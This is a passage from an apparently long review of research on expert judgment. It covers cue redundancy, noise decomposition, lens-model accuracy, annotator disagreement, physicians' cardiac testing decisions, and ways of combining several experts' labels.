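|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 87% |

The last column assumes that the cues are normally distributed and that both experts say yes to half of the cases. The cue overlap is 0 in every row. If each expert used only one cue and the two cues correlated at 0.5, their judgments would also correlate at only 0.5, and they would label 67% of cases alike. The choice of cues therefore affects agreement more when experts use fewer cues.

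An exercise with uncorrelated cues can make experts seem to disagree more than they do at work. Real cases can hide differences between the experts' policies.

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, developed a more general model. For two experts who are equally consistent and concentrate their weights to the same degree, it can be written as

$$r = \frac{\rho_c + (1-\rho_c)\sum w_iw'_i}{\left[\rho_c + (1-\rho_c)\sum w_i^2\right](1+\delta)}$$

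Here $\rho_c$ is the average correlation between cues, and $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the weights the two experts give to cue $i$, which add up to 1 for each expert. $\delta$ is the random variation in an expert's ratings divided by the variation that comes from the cues. As $\rho_c$ approaches 1, the terms containing the weights disappear, and only the random variation in the ratings reduces agreement. Broomell and Budescu found that, over most of the possible range, a small change in the correlation between cues affects agreement more than an equal change in the correlation between the experts' weights, especially when there are many cues.

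The test of the model used 16 self-proclaimed experts from fantasy baseball leagues, who estimated the value of unnamed players from a few statistics. In a second session a few days later, half of the 40 players were repeats, which allowed an estimate of each person's inconsistency.

| Cues shown | Average correlation between cues | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five batting statistics | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
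| Four of these, chosen to overlap less | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Four of these, chosen to overlap more | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Five pitching statistics | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions were close and in the right order. But they used weights and inconsistency estimated from the same people's ratings, so the test mainly shows that the model's simplifications caused little error. Members of the second group agreed with each other more than members of the first did, although their cues were less correlated, so the weights and inconsistency clearly mattered too.

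Broomell and Budescu conclude that completely uncorrelated experts must be very rare, but this depends on their assumption that nobody gives a cue a negative weight. Eleven of the Plymouth doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to smokers, and three were significantly more likely. Experts who interpret a cue in opposite ways can be uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, however redundant the cues are.

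Redundancy also helps explain why experts' policies differ. Brehmer (1994), in *The Psychology of Linear Judgment Models*, argues that wide differences are unsurprising because many combinations of weights lead to the same accuracy. Suppose six cues each correlate at 0.4 with the true outcome and at 0.5 with one another. A sum of any three then correlates at 0.49 with the outcome, and a sum of all six at 0.52. Two experts who each used three of the cues, with none in common, would be equally accurate, and experience would give neither much reason to change.

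Brehmer concludes that researchers should look for stability in accuracy rather than in cue weights. That makes sense for explaining how experts learn, but it matters less to the people being judged. In this example, the two equally accurate experts still label 23% of cases differently.

### Strictness, policy and inconsistency

Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, the 2021 book they wrote with Daniel Kahneman, describe three sources of unwanted variation between people who judge the same cases:

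- Level noise comes from differences in strictness. One judge gives longer sentences than another on average.
- Pattern noise comes from stable differences in how people respond to particular cases. A generally strict judge may be lenient with young offenders, for example.
- Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times.

In one sentencing study, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In an insurance audit reported in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55%, while executives had expected 10%. These figures measure how much the experts disagreed but don't explain why.

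To find out why, researchers divide up the variance:

$$\text{total noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper on radiation oncology, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so published figures for pattern noise may also include occasion noise.

Suppose ten loan officers rate the same firms from 0 to 100, then rate them again a month later. Different officers' ratings of the same firm have an average variance of 225. The officers' average ratings have a variance of 36, which is level noise. The squared difference between an officer's two ratings of the same firm averages 144, and half of this, 72, is occasion noise. That leaves 117 for stable pattern noise, or 52% of the total. Without the second round, the analyst could only report a combined 189 for stable pattern noise and occasion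 noise.

The measured amount of occasion noise depends on the time between rounds. *Decision System Engineering* estimates that this noise makes up at least 20% of a person's own error when a second guess follows immediately, and at least 49% when it comes three weeks later.

#### Two attempts to separate the sources

Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) made the largest recent attempt to measure these components among experts, in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*. They analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 biomedical experts gave to published papers. Differences in the experts' severity accounted for 26% of the variance, and differences between the papers for 18%. But the experts chose which papers to recommend, and the lowest rating was "good", so the papers probably varied less in quality than a random sample would.

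The experts could also tag papers, for instance as a "new finding" or "good for teaching". Ward and colleagues reduced the tags to six factors and let each expert weight them differently. They attributed 49.5% of the variance to these differences in weighting, 11.5% to severity and 7% to papers and journals. When they shuffled the factors among the papers, the share attributed to weighting fell to 0.6%.

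The 49.5% is probably much too high. These shares add up to 68%, but the paper also reports that the whole model explained only 42% of the variance. This may be because the researchers added up the variances of the experts' weights without allowing for how much the factors vary. If so, and if the 42% is right, differences in weighting account for only about 7% of the variance and severity for about 21%. The experts also assigned the tags themselves, so a difference in how they used tags could look like a difference in how they weighted a paper's qualities. At least three quarters of the papers had only one rating, and nobody rated the same paper twice for the study, so it can't separate occasion noise from the rest.

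When ten human-resources consultants classified repeated cases, they gave the same label 71% of the time for employees and 60% of the time for employers. If they used two labels equally often, a consultant's first and second labels would correlate at 0.42 for employees and 0.20 for employers. The average correlations between different consultants were 0.42 and 0.16. On that assumption, the consultants agreed with one another about as well as with themselves, so stable differences in policy could explain almost none of their disagreement.

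If the experts used all three labels equally often, their chance-corrected agreement with themselves would be about 0.57 and 0.40, well below perfect agreement. The shares of the labels are unreported, so the experts may or may not have used them equally often.

### Whether a different policy counts as noise

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, reply to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein from the lens-model tradition. They point out that stable pattern noise is what lens-model researchers have long called a judgement policy. This policy reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience, and often leads to honest differences of opinion. They therefore want people to examine such differences instead of treating them only as noise.

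They also offer a way to separate policy from inconsistency:

$$r_a \approx G R_1 R_2$$

$r_a$ is the correlation between two experts' judgements, and $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of their models. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the correlations between each expert's judgements and the predictions of that expert's model. In a study of 16 insurance managers who assessed job applicants, $R$ ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 on new cases. Even if the managers with the lowest and highest values had identical policies, their judgements would correlate at only about 0.32 (0.45 × 0.70). Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that two experts use different cues.

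Doherty and colleagues suggest using $1 - R^2$ to estimate occasion noise, but this works only if the model describes the expert well. A linear regression explains 63% of the variance in Ines's labels for all 64 firms, although she never contradicts herself. The other 37% would wrongly count as occasion noise. Having the expert label the same cases more than once avoids this problem.

The US agency that enforces safety rules for trucking companies noticed that identical violations led to different fines, depending on the region and the investigator. In 2005 a team that included one of the paper's authors had investigators set fines for the same cases, then estimated how much weight each investigator gave to criteria such as culpability and past conduct. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed and hadn't known that they weighted the criteria differently.

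These differences were honest, but they were unwanted because a company's fine depended on who happened to investigate it. The two sides mostly agree about the facts, and Sibony and Sunstein also say that pattern noise reflects people's values and preferences. The two sides disagree about what to do next. Doherty and colleagues rightly point out that an organisation that averages its experts' judgements without looking at their policies may never learn that one of them had a better reason for using a cue.

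### What recent studies of annotators found

Annotators label texts or images, often to train AI models. Most aren't experts in the subject, but researchers often have many of them label the same items and keep each person's labels, which makes it easier to study how individuals differ.

#### Strictness and the boundaries between labels

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator's agreement with them was only 0.08 and 0.11 on AC1, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Differences in strictness can explain much of this disagreement. Even if all three had ranked the items in the same order, labelling such different shares as stigma would have limited these scores to about 0.27 and 0.17. The actual scores were lower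 still, so the annotators probably also disagreed about which items were more stigmatising.

Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found that 82 people labelling the emotions in texts differed in how many labels they used and which ones they combined. Most people used about as many labels as others did for the same texts, but one averaged almost two more per text. Even after adjustment for how many labels each person tended to use, annotators differed in which pairs of emotions they applied together. For example, someone might often apply both "anger" and "annoyance" to a text but rarely both "joy" and "excitement". Some of this variation would occur by chance, so it would be useful to check whether the same people combine the same labels in both halves of their work.

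The researchers also warn that missing answers can look like disagreement. One of three annotators labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages from a Hemingway novel. This person's agreement with the other two was about 0.08 for the whole novel, but 0.38 and 0.39 for the 184 passages alone.

#### Repeated labels

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, no rating changed by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, at 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that annotators differ in stable ways, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, because even random ratings would be within one point of each other about half the time.

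In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators who had agreed only weakly in the first round scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own first scores. Their early disagreement therefore wasn't a stable difference in how they scored texts. Random slips wouldn't explain why they moved closer together, so they had probably come to understand the scale in a more similar way.

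Inconsistency can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person twice divided several texts into passages and labelled each passage's function. In two of the texts, the labels came in much the same order both times but were often shifted by one passage. A simple count of matching labels would understate how consistent this person was.

#### Stated reasons

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether annotators can be identified from their explanations. They used the same four annotators' labels and explanations as Chew and colleagues. Kappa between any two annotators' labels was only 0.31 to 0.41. The researchers turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed the part that reflected the sentences being labelled, and trained a program to recognise the annotator. On new sentence pairs, the program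 was right 57.3% of the time from one explanation and 96.4% from the average of 50, compared with 25% by chance.

The annotators had stable habits, but these may have had little to do with how they chose their labels. One wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words such as "may" and "could". Writing style alone identified the annotator 50.2% of the time. To learn about cue use, an analyst would have to check whether each annotator repeatedly mentioned the same kinds of evidence.

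Chew and colleagues looked at whether annotators accepted one another's labels and explanations as valid. Acceptance varied most with the assessor's strictness (variance 1.16), then with the difficulty of the item (0.94). The variance for particular pairs of annotators, who might share a way of reading the sentences, was only 0.23.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit stable individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. But their own test requires the variance for pairs, and for the person who wrote the label, to be much larger than the variance for items, and it was much smaller. The pairs also included annotators assessing their own work, which they may have been more willing to accept. The results are better evidence that annotators differ in strictness than that they interpret the sentences differently.

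#### Differences in how people respond to a cue

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tested whether different people give the same cue different weights. In one of their datasets, 262 annotators rated how offensive online comments were. Hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger annotators. Age had no clear effect of its own, so comparing the two groups' average ratings would have missed this difference. The researchers tested very many effects and found different patterns in different datasets, so the age difference needs confirmation.

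## Judging whether reliance on few cues harms decisions

Experts who use different cues can be equally accurate, so an expert who ignores half the file may still decide well. To show otherwise, an analyst needs to know how the cases turned out. The human-resources and bail studies lacked this information. The ten consultants labelled employees and employers as normal or unusual, but there was no list of correct labels to check theirs against. Dhami's bail studies recorded magistrates' decisions but not whether defendants later failed to appear in court or committed another offence.

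When the invented bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the firm would have repaid it. Suppose the officers refuse most firms that have missed a payment, and lend to such a firm only if it looks strong in every other way. Few of the firms they accept will default, so an analyst who studies only the bank's borrowers may wrongly conclude that a missed payment is a poor warning sign. Other decisions have no true outcome. A traffic judge's sentence can't be correct in the way that a diagnosis can, although it may achieve an aim such as preventing further offences.

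### Dividing accuracy into its parts

When outcomes are available, the lens model equation shows what limits an expert's accuracy. The analyst fits two weighted sums of the same cues, one to the expert's judgements and one to the true outcomes. In the form that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, the equation is

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $r_a$ is accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes.
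- $R_e$ is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the outcome model. It shows how much a weighted sum of these cues can reveal about the outcome.
- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the predictions of the expert's model.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
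- $C$ is unmodelled knowledge, the correlation between the two models' errors. It is positive if the expert knows something useful that the weighted sums miss, such as a cue the analyst didn't record or an interaction between cues.

Suppose an expert has a matching of 0.9, a consistency of 0.7 and no unmodelled knowledge, and predictability is 0.8. Accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Perfect consistency alone would raise it to 0.72, while perfect weights alone would raise it only to 0.56. Inconsistency therefore reduces this expert's accuracy more than imperfect weights do.

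Ignoring a valid cue usually lowers matching, but it may raise consistency, because a short list is easier to apply the same way every time. Predictability doesn't change, because it depends on the cues available. Suppose six equally useful signs correlate at 0.5 with one another. An officer who uses three of them has a matching of 0.94 instead of 1. If the shorter list raises consistency from 0.75 to above 0.80, accuracy improves.

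$R_s$ is also below 1 for someone like Ines, who never contradicts herself but whose labels don't follow a weighted sum of the cues, so a value below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that an expert is inconsistent.

### Fifty years of lens model studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined the results of 78 papers from 1954 to 2006. It left out studies without true outcomes but still covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. In the average task, 19 people made 88 judgements each.

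| Tasks | Accuracy | Matching | Predictability | Consistency | Unmodelled knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

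People matched the outcome much less well when they had more than three cues. Someone who used half of a set of equally useful, uncorrelated cues would get a matching of 0.71, but so might someone who used every cue with poor weights. The drop is therefore consistent with reliance on few cues but doesn't prove it. Karelaia and Hogarth recorded how many cues people saw, not how many they used, and averaged the results of everyone who did the same task. Their data therefore can't show whether the people who used fewer cues were less accurate.

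Consistency hardly changed with the number of cues. This counts against the idea that people apply a short list of cues more consistently, although the comparison is between different tasks, not between long and short lists for the same task.

Accuracy averaged 0.61 in tasks with uncorrelated cues and 0.54 in tasks with highly correlated cues, even though correlated cues can stand in for one another. The gap arose partly because tasks with correlated cues usually had more cues. When Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the number of cues and for predictability, correlation between cues had no significant effect on accuracy, but people still matched the outcome less well when cues were correlated.

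The opportunity to learn may explain some of this. In tasks with highly correlated cues, the product of matching and consistency averaged 0.83 where people had several rounds to learn and 0.46 where they didn't. With uncorrelated cues, it was about 0.73 either way. Only 12 or 13 tasks on each side had highly correlated cues, but the results suggest that redundancy is more useful to people who have had time to learn which cues can replace one another.

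Experts did no better than novices overall, but they faced less predictable tasks, so the raw averages aren't a fair comparison. After adjusting for predictability and for knowledge the models didn't capture, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent, but that they were no more accurate and their weighting of cues fit the task no better. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and researchers seldom gave experts and novices the same task.

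The experts' higher unmodelled knowledge is a reason not to rely on regression weights alone, since a model of only the recorded cues would miss it. With the experts' averages in the equation, the weighted cues account for an accuracy of about 0.42, and unmodelled knowledge adds about 0.06.

### When a few cues are enough

How much an expert loses by ignoring cues depends heavily on how strongly the cues correlate. Suppose $k$ cues are equally important and any two of them correlate at $\rho$. The correlation between the sum of $n$ of the cues and the sum of all $k$ is

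$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}}$$

For ten cues, this gives:

| Correlation between cues | One cue used | Three cues used | Five cues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the best policy is to add up all ten cues, someone who adds up only three achieves little more than half of the accuracy that all ten would allow when the cues are uncorrelated, and nine tenths when the three correlate at 0.5 with the rest. If the cues are also normally distributed and half of the cases get each label, that person would give the same label as the full sum in 68% of cases when the cues are uncorrelated, and in 86% when they correlate at 0.5.

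Even when cues aren't redundant, a few can be enough if one matters far more than the others. Suppose four uncorrelated cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first cue alone correlates at 0.87 with the weighted sum of all four, and the first two, weighted 8 and 4, correlate with it at 0.97. Weighting all four equally gives a correlation of only 0.81, so an expert who did that would do worse here than one who used only the first cue.

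Many people seem to make roughly that mistake. Karelaia and Hogarth found that average accuracy was lowest, at 0.51, in tasks where each cue deserved more weight than all the less important ones together, compared with 0.66 where all the cues deserved equal weight. Matching and consistency were also lowest in the first kind of task, which is where a one-cue rule works best. Most of these participants were novices, and Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people need some expertise to use such rules well.

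Ignoring weak cues can also help someone who has had few cases to learn from. Suppose three of ten uncorrelated cues correlate at 0.4 with the outcome and the other seven at 0.1. If a person learns the weights by regression from 30 past cases, their predictions for new cases will correlate with the outcome at about 0.62 using all ten cues and about 0.66 using only the three strong ones. With 200 past cases, the correlations are about 0.73 and 0.69. The weak cues help only when there are enough cases to estimate their weights. However, a person with 30 cases would still need some other way to know which three cues are strong.

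Reading more of the file also takes time. Suppose ten equally important warning signs correlate at 0.5 with one another, and their sum correlates at 0.7 with whether a firm defaults. If the bank labels half of all firms risky and half of them default, an officer using all ten signs would be right about 75% of the time, and one using three would be right about 72% of the time. The officer using three would have to look up the other seven signs for about 36 firms to get one more label right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the extra reading takes and how much a wrong label costs the bank.

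Hogarth and Karelaia examined several of these conditions together by comparing rules for choosing between two options using three cues. Besides weighted sums, equal weights and take-the-best, they tested a single cue and a rule called CONF, which checks the cues until two favour the same option. The true importance of the cues determined which shortcut worked best. The choice between shortcuts mattered less when the cues were correlated or the outcome was hard to predict.

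They also asked how well a person has to weigh cues to beat the best shortcut. They scored people by multiplying matching by consistency, and people generally needed a high score. A rough calculation shows why. If ten equally important cues correlate with one another at 0.5, a rule that applies any one of them without error scores 0.74. The average score in the later meta-analysis was 0.66, so a person who weighs all ten cues with average skill would be less accurate than the rule. This comparison favours the rule, since a person who relies on one cue may misread it or forget to apply it.

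Using a shortcut well requires knowing which one suits the task. Relying on the top cue gives a matching of 0.87 when the four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, but only 0.50 when they deserve equal weight. Hogarth and Karelaia also describe a simulation by Barbara Fasolo and colleagues of choices among 21 options with six attributes. When the attributes differed in importance, using a single one secured at least 90% of the total value. When the attributes were negatively correlated and the rule weighted them equally, using more of them gave better choices. Product attributes are often negatively correlated, since better products usually cost more.

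### Whether experts choose the relevant cues

James Shanteau, who co-wrote the study of livestock judges, argued in 1992 that experts differ from novices mainly in how well they pick relevant cues, not in how many they use. Both may use only a few. If he is right, relying on a few cues is a sign of poor judgement only when they are the wrong ones.

A 1987 study by Shanteau, Richard Ettenson and Jack Krogstad fits this argument best. Professional auditors and accounting students judged whether items in invented company accounts were material, meaning important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Both groups used about three cues on average, but only the auditors relied mainly on one of them.

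A count of cues doesn't show how much weight a person gives each one. If one person gives three uncorrelated cues weights of 8, 1 and 1, the first cue accounts for 97% of the variation in that person's weighted sum. If another person weights the cues equally, it accounts for a third. An analyst with enough cases would report that both people use three cues.

The auditor study had no true outcome against which to check the auditors' judgments. Researchers can test whether auditors agree about what is material, or whether they follow professional guidance, but nobody can check afterwards whether an item really was material. The study shows that training and experience are associated with concentrating on one cue, but a researcher who calls that cue the relevant one has to assume that the auditing profession is right about it.

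Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, tested 12 experienced student soil judges and found that irrelevant information affected their judgements. A lecture on the problem made little difference. Interactive practice then reduced this influence, and the judgements became more accurate. Because both changed together, the study is closer to a test of Shanteau's argument. However, the same judges had the lecture before the practice, so some of the improvement may have come from more time on the task.

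Training might make judgments worse if it teaches people to notice more irrelevant cues. Yates, McDaniel and Brown used this idea to explain why novices sometimes forecast share prices better than people with more training. They expected graduate finance students to attend to only a few of the relevant cues and to be strongly influenced by many irrelevant ones. In a lens model, both faults would lower matching, but only the first involves using too few cues.

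Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts' cue weights matched outcomes no better than novices' did. This seems to count against the relevance argument, because experts who choose more relevant cues should have weights closer to the right ones. But the experts and novices mostly judged different things, and if an expert used a relevant cue that the researchers didn't record, it would count as unmodelled knowledge instead of matching. A fair test would give both groups the same cases, with known outcomes and the irrelevant information that real files contain.

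The answer may also depend on the field. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, notes that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found their performance poor, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in fields such as physics and found theirs impressive. On this account, both groups of researchers were right about the tasks they studied. The lens model studies offer some support, since people in field studies were more consistent when outcomes were more predictable (a correlation of 0.52 across 45 tasks). Good matching was not significantly more common in the predictable tasks, so the support is stronger for consistency than for relevance.

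### More information and more confidence

If experts who use few cues were missing a lot, giving them more information should make them more accurate. In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described an experiment on this with eight expert horse-race handicappers. The handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse's past performance, such as the jockey's record and the days since its last race. Each chose the five he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40.

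The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, reports that the handicappers then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, using data that concealed which races they were. They ranked each race four times, with more of their chosen facts each time, and rated their confidence. Average accuracy was the same with five facts as with 40. As the information increased, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy when they had five facts, but they became overconfident with more.

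The handicappers also became less consistent. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces a passage of the talk in which Slovic reports that when they judged a race a second time, they changed their rankings more if they had more information. This could explain the flat accuracy even if the additional facts were useful. If those facts raised the accuracy of a perfectly consistent handicapper from 0.50 to 0.55 but reduced consistency from 0.80 to 0.73, actual accuracy would be 0.40 either way.

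The experiment was small. If the handicappers picked about one winner in five, the standard error at each level of information would be about two percentage points for all eight together and about six for one alone. An average improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed, and the differences between individuals may be mostly chance. Because the same people judged each race again as they received more facts, they may also have stuck to their earlier rankings and become more confident through repetition.

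Stuart Oskamp found a similar pattern in 1965, according to the CIA chapter. Thirty-two psychologists read a man's case file in four parts and answered the same 25 questions about his personality after each part. Their confidence rose greatly, but their accuracy hardly improved. The study used only one case file, so the later parts may have contained little that helped answer the questions.

Neither experiment shows that using few cues does harm. The handicappers picked their own five facts, so the results suggest that experts who can choose their cues may lose little by using only a few. The results also show that experts' greater confidence after seeing more cues is poor evidence that their judgments improved. We can learn little from either result about experts who choose the wrong five facts.

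### Doctors who overlook heart attacks

Correlations can understate the harm of ignoring a cue. Suppose 200 of 10,000 emergency patients are having a heart attack, and a rare sign appears in four patients, three of whom are having one. The sign explains only about 1% of the variation in who is having a heart attack. A doctor who ignores it would score almost as well on the lens model's measure, but could miss three patients who might otherwise have lived. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the lens model equation treats errors in either direction as equally serious, which may be wrong outside the laboratory.

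The most detailed evidence of harm comes from a hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied whether doctors ordered a stress test or a cardiac catheterisation, two tests that can reveal a blocked artery, in 246,265 emergency visits between 2010 and 2015. They trained a machine-learning model on two thirds of the data to predict test results, using only information that existed before the decision. They then used the model on the remaining visits to identify groups of patients whom the doctors might have misjudged.

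#### Whether the doctors' model was too simple

To compare the complexity of the doctors' decisions with that of the risk, Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted a series of lasso regressions that predicted test results from up to 1,500 cues. The version that best predicted the results of new tests used 224 cues, while the one that best predicted whether doctors ordered a test used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped to predict which tests would find a blockage, but not whom the doctors tested.

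Forty-nine cues is more than a few, but the figure describes all the hospital's doctors together, and each doctor might use a different small set. The lasso's selection among correlated cues is also somewhat arbitrary, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer interpret only the number of cues, not which cues were selected. There is firmer evidence that the doctors as a group made no visible use of information that would have improved their decisions.

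The doctors mostly used the 49 cues sensibly, in that cues more closely related to a blockage were generally also more closely related to testing. But they gave chest pain too much weight. Patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. More generally, the doctors gave too much weight to symptoms and demographic facts and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. Their errors therefore came from misjudging prominent cues as well as from ignoring others.

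#### Whether patients suffered

A disagreement between doctors and a model doesn't show that the doctors were wrong, because they see things the records leave out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer demonstrate this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They had ECGs for some of the patients but had left them out of the main model. Adding the ECGs lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients. The original model had overestimated the risk because it lacked the ECGs, which the doctors could see.

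They therefore checked what happened to the patients the doctors hadn't tested. Some doctors may have recognised a high risk but judged the patient too frail for treatment. To reduce the number of such cases, the researchers looked at patients who hadn't received an ECG, a cheap and harmless check that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 4.3% of these patients had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend testing when the risk is above 2%.

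The most persuasive evidence comes from differences between shifts. Patients seen by some triage teams were more likely to be tested, and which team they saw depended largely on when they arrived. Among patients at highest predicted risk, the death rate within a year was about 2.5 percentage points, or about a third, lower for those who arrived during the shifts that tested most than for those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Across all patients, more testing made no significant difference to deaths. The comparison isn't a randomised trial, and teams that order more tests might also give better care in other ways, but better care should also have helped patients at lower risk of a blockage.

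Doctors also tested many people who were unlikely to benefit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved. They found both kinds of error again in 4.4 million visits by patients with Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Too much caution or eagerness to bill for tests could explain the excess testing, but neither would explain why doctors also missed patients at high risk.

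This is strong evidence that bad testing decisions harmed patients, but weaker evidence that ignoring cues caused those decisions. Of the high-risk patients who went untested, 74% belonged to the fifth of patients whose risk a 49-cue model understated most. That figure is partly due to the researchers choosing patients whom the full model rated as high risk, because almost any other model would tend to rate such patients lower. The weight doctors gave to typical symptoms could also explain some of the missed cases, since doctors are less likely to think of a heart attack when a patient has no chest pain.

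Experience seemed to help. Doctors who had been out of training longer ordered fewer tests overall but more for the patients at highest risk. This fits Shanteau's view that experts learn what is relevant, although the hospital's more experienced doctors may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer contrast their result with older research in which simple formulas beat experts whose reasoning seemed too complicated. The amount of data may account for much of the difference. Their model was trained on 5,188 visits in which patients were tested, enough to estimate the value of many weak cues. A doctor who has seen far fewer confirmed blockages may be right not to trust their own impression of each weak cue. That doctor's patients could still be safer if the hospital used its records to estimate how much weight each cue should get.

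## Using the findings to improve decisions and labelled data

An organisation that knows what is wrong with its experts' labels can choose a remedy that fits the fault. Each remedy corrects one kind of fault and may not fix others.

| Fault | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts miss different cues | Combine their judgements | They may all miss the same cue |
| An expert applies a good policy inconsistently | Use a model of the expert instead | The model copies a poor choice of cues |
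| Experts attend to weak cues, or each follow a different rule | Give them all one short decision tree | The tree mishandles unusual combinations |
| An expert gives cues the wrong weights | Show the expert the true weights | The expert may apply them inconsistently |
| Experts interpret a category differently | Split it into separate criteria | The criteria may leave something out |

### Combining several experts

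Averaging ratings reduces random error even if all the experts use the same policy for weighting cues. In the lens model equation, consistency measures how closely a person's judgements follow their own policy. If ten loan officers share one policy, each has a consistency of 0.70, and their errors are independent, the average of their ratings has a consistency of 0.95.

Averaging officers' ratings makes up for ignored cues only if the officers ignore different ones. Suppose six uncorrelated cues each correlate at 0.3 with default, and two perfectly consistent officers each add up three of them. Each officer's ratings correlate at 0.52 with default. The average of their ratings correlates at 0.73 if they have no cues in common, but stays at 0.52 if they use the same three.

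A majority vote can waste the advantage of having experts who check different cues. Suppose any one of three serious warning signs is reason enough to refuse a loan, and each of three officers checks a different one. A firm with only one of the signs gets one vote for "risky" and two for "safe", so the bank lends to it. Having the officers share what they found before they vote would prevent this mistake.

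Verboven and colleagues combined the labels from their ten human-resources experts by voting. In one version, all votes counted equally. In a second, a vote counted for more if the expert had rated their own work experience as more relevant, and in a third, if the expert had rated the task as easier. The researchers compared the winning labels with those of three outlier-detection programs, which marked the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 15% of cases as outliers. One program was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce typical records and gives a high score to any it reproduces badly.

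| Agreement with | Equal votes | Weighted by relevance | Weighted by ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.54–0.62 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Isolation forest | 0.54–0.59 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.49–0.64 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.64–0.79 |

Weighting the votes raised agreement in every comparison, but the comparisons all reuse the same labels. The published figures are all multiples of 1/39, so the vote seems to have covered only 39 cases. If so, agreement with the autoencoder at the 5% cut-off rose from 21 cases to 27 or 30.

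The weights could have raised agreement without making the labels more correct. Ten equal votes often tie, and unequal weights break most ties. The vote could also produce "undecided", a label the programs never gave. If the experts who found the task hard chose "undecided" more often, giving them less weight would have made the result more like a program's output.

High agreement between a vote and a program doesn't show that either is accurate. If each is right in about 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 68% of cases, but if each is right in only about 60% and they make the same mistakes, they agree on all of them. Verboven and colleagues take the higher agreement as evidence that the experts judged their own ability fairly well and that the programs are accurate, but each conclusion depends on the other.

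They did test the programs on some cases with known answers. The autoencoder ranked 82% of the 89 employee records containing a data error among the most unusual 10%. It did the same for seven of ten employers that a panel had altered to make them implausible. This shows that it can find faulty records, but not that it can identify the employers a consultant should worry about.

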